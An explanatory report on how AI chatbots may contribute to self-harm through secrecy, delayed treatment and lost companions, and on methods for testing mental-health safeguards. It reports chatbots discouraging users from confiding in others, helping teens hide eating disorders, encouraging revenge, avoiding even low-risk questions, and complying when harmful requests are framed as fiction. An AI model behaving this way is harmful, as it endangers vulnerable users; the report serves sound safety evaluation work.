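Science News' *More young people are looking to AI chatbots for mental health help* reports that more than 60% of young people who used chatbots for this purpose had told nobody about it. The figure comes from a nationally representative American survey of just over 1,000 people aged 12 to 21. That doesn't mean they had hidden suicidal thoughts, or that a chatbot had asked them to keep quiet. A teenager may see no need to tell anyone about a chat over exam nerves.

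In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, promising confidentiality was among the three chatbot behaviours most closely associated with reliance on AI. The correlation was modest (0.28), and either could cause the other, because people who rely on a chatbot may be more likely to ask for such a promise. Participants had often experienced at least one of three harmful behaviours (54.0%), including being discouraged from talking to others, but the combined figure doesn't show how common discouragement was.

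There is less direct evidence of chatbots helping people hide things. Mock and colleagues give an example of a chatbot supporting a teenager's secrecy when there was a risk of self-harm, but they report no separate rate for this. CBS News reported on a 2025 test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT told supposed 13-year-olds how to conceal eating disorders. The group rated more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, but that figure covers many kinds of danger besides concealment. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, includes a parent's account of a chatbot giving a child similar help.

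Only case reports connect secrecy to deaths. One is the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged Adam Raine from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Controlled tests could at least measure how chatbots contribute to secrecy. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) includes a suitable scenario, in which a simulated user fears their family will discover their restrictive eating and asks for secrecy.

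Parental alerts and advice to talk to a trusted adult counter secrecy, but only after the system detects a danger. A user can ask for help with an excuse, or ask who can read the chat, without mentioning self-harm. Adam's Law will require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from confiding in adults, but only from July 2027, and it won't protect a 19-year-old.

One basic rule would be never to promise confidentiality the chatbot can't guarantee. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey might welcome this, since they rated openness about the limits of privacy as more important than warmth. Developers could also train the chatbot not to help hide an injury or illness, and to help the user decide whom to tell and how much to say. It should still help the user keep things private from someone dangerous, such as a violent parent.

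Some people will stop talking to a chatbot that won't promise secrecy. In an essay on why people hide suicidal thoughts, Speaking of Suicide (2025) lists shame, a wish to protect parents from blame, and fear that somebody will call the police and force them into hospital. It also notes that some people don't want anyone to stop them. An honest chatbot can't do much about a user who wants secrecy for that reason, and that user may move to a chatbot that promises it.

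### Relief that delays treatment

Harm can also follow from conversations that go well. A man with worsening depression talks to a chatbot for fifteen minutes on a bad night and feels better. By morning the problem seems less urgent, so he doesn't ring his doctor. The same thing happens a few weeks later. His conversations are short, he never becomes attached to the chatbot, and its replies are sensible, but his depression goes untreated.

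In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 74.8% of participants found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often. Common Sense Media (2025) warns that an empathetic tone can feel helpful while delaying real intervention, and Zuromski and colleagues share this concern about teenagers. Both are expert judgements, and neither source measured a delay.

The best available figures partly contradict the idea that chatbots keep people from professional help. Most of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants used the chatbot in addition to treatment they were already getting, and only 15.3% had gone the past year without professional help. However, people could qualify for the survey by having symptoms of a diagnosed condition or treatment for one, which favours those who had already seen a professional. Someone who had put off a first appointment because a chatbot helped would have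 been less likely to qualify. More than a quarter (27.7%) said they had turned to AI partly because their concern didn't seem serious enough for professional help, and some of them may have been right.

Many people wouldn't get prompt treatment anyway. Peart and colleagues cite English data from 2023 in which fewer than half of adults with symptoms of a common mental health condition were receiving medication or psychological therapy. In another survey, 42% of people who had waited for community mental health care said they got worse while waiting. A chatbot can't delay care for someone who is already on a six-month waiting list and has no appointment yet.

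Feeling better after talking to a chatbot may well lead some people to delay treatment and others to seek it. Suppose 1,000 people feel better after talking to a chatbot, and 200 of them would otherwise have sought treatment that month. If 40 of the 200 put it off, and the chatbot persuades 50 of the other 800 to make an appointment, 10 more people seek treatment overall. Those who delay could still be the ones in most danger. Satisfaction surveys can't identify either group, because everyone in both feels better.

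No current safeguard targets this gap. Crisis referrals appear only after signs of a crisis, and session limits apply only after long use. The closest safeguard is ordinary advice to see a professional, which is easy to ignore once a bad night has passed. Companion apps may also make matters worse in a crisis. In the Singapore-led test, their replies substituted for professional care about twice per conversation when users had suicidal thoughts, and almost six times when users were planning suicide.

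Common Sense Media wants chatbots to say plainly that they can't assess a person's situation or recognise every warning sign. This disclaimer is easy to add, but users may learn to skip it. A chatbot with memory could do more by asking a user, a week later, whether they called their doctor and, if not, what got in the way. This would require storing a note about the user's mental health and raising a painful subject when they may have come for something else. Regular check-ins could also make the chatbot feel more like a companion. The best version would be optional and would stop once the user had found care.

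### Losing a companion

People can lose a companion chatbot when the company updates the model, restricts what it will discuss, bars their age group or closes. A user who relied on it for comfort suddenly loses that comfort, and may have nobody to tell or feel too embarrassed to explain the loss. Under Klonsky and May's theory, a valued attachment can help keep a person invested in living, so losing one could weaken that investment even if the attachment was to a program.

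The evidence on self-harm here is mainly case reports. Moore and colleagues found that fear of a "unique" or "conscious" chatbot being erased was a consistent theme in their participants' logs. Users designed rituals and coded messages to preserve their chatbot's personality between sessions. One believed a company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would take revenge or die trying. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first, then encouraged retribution.

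Morrin describes a man with diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who died in April 2025 after ChatGPT claimed to be a woman whom OpenAI had killed. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* lists what appears to be the same man, and he may also be the user in Moore and colleagues' logs, so the three accounts may describe one death. Because his beliefs about the chatbot were delusional, the case can't show how losing a companion affects someone without delusions.

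There is better evidence that people become attached enough to chatbots to grieve losing them. Mock and colleagues cite *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, a 2026 study by Julian De Freitas and others, among research showing that adults form attachment-like relationships with chatbots. But most people who grieve don't harm themselves or become suicidal.

The usual safeguards work poorly when a companion chatbot changes or a user loses access to it. A risk detector can respond if the user returns to the changed chatbot and says they want to die, but a company that has closed the user's account receives no more messages and cannot notice the danger. Character.AI limited minors' daily use before it ended their open-ended chats, which gave them some time to adjust. Reducing use gradually doesn't help when a routine model update changes a companion's personality overnight.

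Companies could announce major changes in advance, let users save their conversations and keep a plain version of the chatbot available for a few weeks to help users find other support. But keeping the old model running costs money, and if it was unsafe, users stay exposed to it for longer. An announcement could also set off a crisis, so it should come with a direct way to reach a person. A bankrupt company may have neither the money nor the staff for any of this. Character.AI's proposed sale makes the problem immediate, because many adults still use its companions, which a new owner could change or remove.

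## Testing whether a safeguard interrupts its pathway

The coverage table for Pennon, the imaginary companion app, uses invented percentages. A real company would have to measure them with tests suited to each pathway. Single prompts can test whether a chatbot refuses to give methods, but endorsement often builds up over several exchanges, so testers need whole conversations. Dependence develops over weeks, so a transcript of one evening can't show whether someone has stopped ringing their friends.

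| Pathway | Shortest useful test | What to record | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method information | Single prompts, each repeated many times | Any reply with usable details | Whether refusals hold late in a conversation |
| Endorsement | Whole conversations with a hopeless user | The first reply that agrees, and any later retraction | Whether a real user's belief grows stronger |
| Dependence | Several weeks of real use | Contact with other people; difficulty stopping | The cause, unless researchers assign versions at random |

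In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,046 messages from public datasets, each with no earlier conversation, and had another model grade the replies from harmful to fully appropriate. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek V3.2 very rarely gave harmful replies, while the other three did so markedly more often. This is an easy way to compare first reactions, but it can't show whether a model would agree with the same user's hopelessness an hour later.

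### What a pass can hide

Some tests are now so easy that they no longer reveal differences between current models. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four published tests of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and several general-purpose models. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. On a set of plainly unsafe requests, every model responded appropriately almost 100% of the time. On a different set of prompts about self-harm and suicide, a model grader judged 44% of GPT-5.1's replies potentially harmful, compared with 12% of GPT-5's and 0.4% of Ash's. When the testers added an innocent-sounding reason for asking, Ash's rate rose to 10%. A company could publish only the near-perfect result, which would be accurate but not very informative.

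A chatbot can also pass by avoiding the subject. Ash almost never directly answered questions that clinicians rated high or very high risk, but it also answered only about 5% of the very-low-risk ones, such as requests for national statistics. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect careful judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

Chatbots that respond well in obvious emergencies may still respond badly in other situations. In a study published in August 2026, the AI oversight non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis. But models still often complied when users asked for fiction or role-play about their own deaths, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported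 on research in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer users to help. Nepal and colleagues' audit followed users who declined a referral, and showed that even a perfect referral score can mislead.

Tests of emergencies are a poor guide to dependence, because a user can become dependent without ever having a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most evaluations in this field have focused on emergencies. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed experts to develop a benchmark that covers a wider range of conversations, but testing more kinds of conversation is no substitute for observing users over weeks.

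### How a simulated-user benchmark works

Having people act out hundreds of suicidal conversations is expensive and raises ethical problems, so many evaluators use one model to play the user and another to grade the conversation. VERA-MH, an open-source benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health, works this way. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *VERA-MH*.

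The recommended test uses 100 personas, which are written profiles of imaginary users. Each profile gives the user's age, history of suicidal thoughts, recent troubles and how much they tend to disclose. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten at none. A model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns. The model is instructed to write as that person would, and to leave if the chatbot seems to have nothing more to offer.

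The grader then rates each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, offers support without validating anything harmful, and respects the limits of AI. For each dimension, it works through a series of mostly yes-or-no questions about failures, starting with the most serious. It stops at the first "yes" and rates the chatbot's behaviour as either potentially harmful or suboptimal. The chatbot gets the best rating only if the grader finds no failure.

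Someone filling in a coverage table needs the answers to those questions as well as the five ratings. The dimension on the limits of AI includes giving harmful information, glamorising suicide and encouraging reliance on AI over human help, which belong to three different harm pathways. The grader stops at the first failure, so finding one of these can prevent it from recording another. Belli and colleagues note that the software could go through every question instead, and it should do so for a coverage table.

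In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared the grader with clinicians, using an earlier version with ten personas. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.77 out of a possible 1. The main grader, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. Both figures are good, but the clinicians all worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rating form. The authors also work for the company and hold equity in it.

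A grader's overall agreement with clinicians matters less than whether it catches dangerous behaviour. The four graders tested caught only 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. Clinicians also sometimes disagreed with one another, and when two of them differed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst.

It helps to measure the dimensions separately. The chatbots' main problem was failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or safe, which a benchmark that measured only detection would have missed. Clinicians found this failure in 53.3% of ratings, but found that the chatbots had failed to notice possible risk in only 1.5%.

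The simulated users are another weak point. When clinicians judged how openly a persona had disclosed its suicidal thoughts, they agreed with the designers' intended level only 36.5% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't be sure that the test includes enough guarded users, who are the hardest to recognise. None of the ten personas was under 18. *SimAI* (2026) describes an attempt to make simulated patients more realistic by representing each patient's thoughts, emotions and behaviour as a connected network. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed these patients and rated them more authentic, on average, than patients from the comparison systems.

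### Changing how the chatbot receives the messages

The same messages can produce different results depending on how the tester enters them. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (2026) is the source of the 87.5% and 50% figures that Peart and colleagues cite. In that study, Liu, Chen and colleagues wrote eight five-message scripts in which a user's suicide risk gradually became clearer. They tried each script on ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao, for 24 combinations of script and chatbot. For each script, experts had set the latest point at which the chatbot should recommend suitable real-world help.

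| What the chatbot received | Suitable help by the experts' deadline | Suitable help by the third message | Suitable help by the fifth message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone, in a new chat | 10 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| All messages so far in one prompt, with an instruction to consider them together | 21 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| An ordinary continuing conversation | 12 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

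The averages combine very different results for each chatbot. Doubao's success rate was 87.5 percentage points lower in a continuing conversation than with the combined prompt, a difference of seven scripts out of eight. Gemini's was 37.5 points lower, while ChatGPT's was 12.5 points higher. An evaluator who pasted all the user's messages into one prompt would have greatly overrated Doubao but not ChatGPT.

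The study can't show what caused the gap, because the formats differed in several ways at once. The combined prompt added an instruction, left out the chatbot's earlier replies, and gathered the warning signs in one place. The scripted user ignored the chatbot's questions, which a real person might have answered. With only eight scripts, the results for each chatbot are also imprecise.

Liu and colleagues included four control scripts about severe distress without suicidal thoughts. The chatbots wrongly identified a suicide risk in 21.7% of replies to the combined prompts, 18.3% in continuing conversations and 11.7% when they received one message at a time. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that a format that helps a chatbot detect risk may also produce more false alarms.

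### Scoring the whole conversation

Suppose two chatbots each end a ten-reply conversation with the same crisis line number. One chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts in its second reply, while the other spent eight replies agreeing that the user was a burden. A test that scores only the last reply would give them the same mark.

Morrin argues that evaluators should score how a whole conversation develops, not only how it ends. The evaluation would report when the chatbot first confirmed a harmful belief, whether it later challenged that belief, and how early and consistently it offered help. Medical schools similarly assess trainee doctors on a whole interview with an actor playing a patient. Researchers could also estimate how many turns usually pass before the first sign of risk, with the methods that medical researchers already use to study the time before a relapse.

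Liu and colleagues' results support the argument, but less strongly for continuing conversations than for isolated messages. With isolated messages, 15 combinations eventually produced suitable help but only 10 did so in time, so scoring only the end point would have hidden five late responses. In continuing conversations, 13 eventually produced suitable help and 12 did so in time, so it would have hidden one.

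Trajectory scores are harder to compare than a single pass rate and need much more grading. Short conversations can also miss slow changes. Morrin notes that newer benchmarks often use five turns, while harmful exchanges can run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks. SIM-VAIL scored every exchange but ended its conversations after ten. One practical compromise is to run many short conversations and a smaller set of very long ones, then check whether the short ones predict failures in the long ones.

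How a conversation ends still matters for immediate dangers. If a chatbot gives dangerous practical information in its last reply, nine good earlier replies don't make up for it. An evaluator should therefore score refusal to give method information by the worst reply and endorsement by the course of the conversation, though neither score measures dependence.

### How many conversations a rare failure needs

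Suppose Pennon tests 300 independent conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. More generally, when *n* conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

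A 1% failure rate might mean a handful of failures a month for a small app. More than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so if each had one such conversation, the same rate would mean more than 10,000 failures a week. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000.

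A recommended VERA-MH run has 200 conversations, 20 of which involve personas with no suicide risk. If a chatbot has no failures in the other 180, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. Belli and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one model at around $220, so 3,000 conversations should cost a few thousand dollars.

Three complications make the real uncertainty larger:

- The grader misses some failures. If it catches 80% of them, finding none in 300 conversations leaves room for a true rate of about 1.25%.
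- Repeated conversations with one persona are not fully independent. A 1% average across 100 personas could mean that the chatbot fails every time with one of them.
- The calculation applies only to conversations like those tested. If real users hint more than the simulated ones do, more simulations won't correct the estimate.

Comparing two versions usually takes more conversations than checking one. Pennon would need about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. A test of 200 conversations could easily show no difference, or suggest that the better version was worse.

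### What 20,000 real conversations can show

Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. A model grader flagged 800 for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's risk detector, which runs separately from the model that writes its replies, had caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80, and the three failures all involved self-injury.

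The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38% (three of 800 conversations). The 800 include the grader's false alarms, so this figure understates the failure rate among users at risk. All three failures were among the 80 conversations that the detector missed, a rate of 3.75%. If the 456 conversations it caught also all involved a real risk, the overall rate among users at risk would be about 0.6%.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues acknowledged that 0.38% was a lower bound, because clinicians had seen only conversations that the grader flagged. For the revised version, clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the grader's or detector's results. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, failures could still occur in up to about 0.5% of all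 conversations.

Only six of the 600 conversations put the safeguard to use, so that bound is weak evidence that it works for users at risk. Zero failures in six is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 39% among those users. The true rate is probably much lower, given the results from the flagged conversations, but the random sample can't establish that. A more informative check would include several hundred conversations in which clinicians had independently confirmed a risk.

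The study still provides an example that test designers would be unlikely to think of when writing simulations. One user had invented a private code for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The detector missed it, but the model that writes Ash's replies interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources.

Slingshot AI employed all but two of the audit's authors and helped fund the research of one of those two. The company's involvement doesn't invalidate the results, and publishing the three failures counts in its favour, but outsiders can't check the private transcripts. The sample included only people who had agreed to share data for research, and they may differ from other users. The audit mainly measured whether crisis resources appeared, so it provides little evidence about endorsement and none about dependence.

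### A sequence for an evaluator

Suppose Pennon rewrites its instruction to take the user's side and wants to know whether the change helps. It could proceed as follows.

1. State the pathway and the step. The new instruction should stop characters from confirming a user's hopeless beliefs, which is part of the endorsement pathway.
2. Choose the outcome before seeing any results. Pennon could count conversations in which a character confirms such a belief at any point, and record how many replies come before it. Clinicians should check a sample of the grader's decisions, including conversations that it passed.
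3. Test the product as deployed. VERA-MH reads only the text a model returns through an API, so it ignores banners, timers and human reviewers, and it judges each conversation without memory of earlier ones. Even Liu and colleagues, who used the public apps, switched memory off and left crisis notices out of their scores. Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how their APIs differ from their apps. Pennon can test its own app with every feature running.
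4. Retest each version. The supplier may change the model without Pennon changing anything. Pennon should also rerun some old conversations whenever it changes the grader, because a new grader can shift the scores by itself. Some personas should stay secret, since developers can tune a chatbot to pass a public set.
5. Check false alarms. The test needs users who are grieving, angry or writing fiction but not suicidal, so that a character can't do well by giving everyone a crisis line.
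6. Follow users. If the simulated results improve, Pennon still has to find out whether real users come to feel less hopeless, stop confiding in the app or move to another one.

The first five steps can be done in days, and a small company can afford them. Following users takes longer and usually requires outside researchers, but without it Pennon can't know whether it has reduced harm.

### Finding out what happens to people

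Morrin recommends assessing people as well as transcripts. After a conversation, researchers could ask how certain a user feels, whether they would consider evidence against a belief and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could later ask about the user's sleep and contact with other people. These answers are more closely related to the harm than a grader's score is, but none of them measures self-harm.

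Incident reports can reveal failures that no test designer anticipated. Morrin proposes that clinicians file short reports of suspected chatbot-related episodes and invite patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers could link these to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records. California's Adam's Law will also require companies to let outsiders report incidents. Reports alone can't show how often harm occurs, because they don't count similar users who came to no harm, and they miss people who never see a clinician.

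Companies hold the data needed to calculate rates. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, and Transluce used it to make its simulations more realistic. Researchers could learn more by drawing their own samples of conversations within a secure system that keeps names separate from the text. Publishing the conversations would be a serious breach of trust, but the results are hard to rely on if the company chooses what outsiders see.

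To learn whether a safeguard causes an improvement, researchers need to assign it at random. They could give some users a standard crisis line number and others a question about what makes calling difficult, then ask both groups whether they contacted anyone. For parental alerts, a company could randomly choose which families get an extra invitation to link accounts. Every family could still use the feature. Comparing invited with uninvited families would avoid the bias that arises when more attentive parents link accounts on their own.

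Trials that measure suicide attempts would have to be very large. If one in 1,000 users in the trial would attempt suicide within a month, and a safeguard would prevent a fifth of those attempts, researchers would need about 350,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The largest companies have enough users, but they would not know about most attempts, so the trial would also need health records.

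The main ethical difficulty with a trial is that someone in the group without the safeguard might be harmed. That is reason enough not to run one for method refusal, since switching it off could contribute to a death. The case for a trial is much stronger when informed people disagree about whether a feature helps, as they do about parental alerts and reminders that a chatbot isn't human. A company that gives such a feature to everyone without a comparison group exposes all its users to a possible harm that it may never detect.

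Researchers can reduce the risk by adding new features to current protections, so that nobody loses an existing safeguard. When a company can't launch a feature everywhere at once, it can randomise the order in which users receive it. It should ask for consent well before a crisis, because someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts can't properly consider a research consent form. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse, and anyone in immediate danger should get help whichever group they are in.
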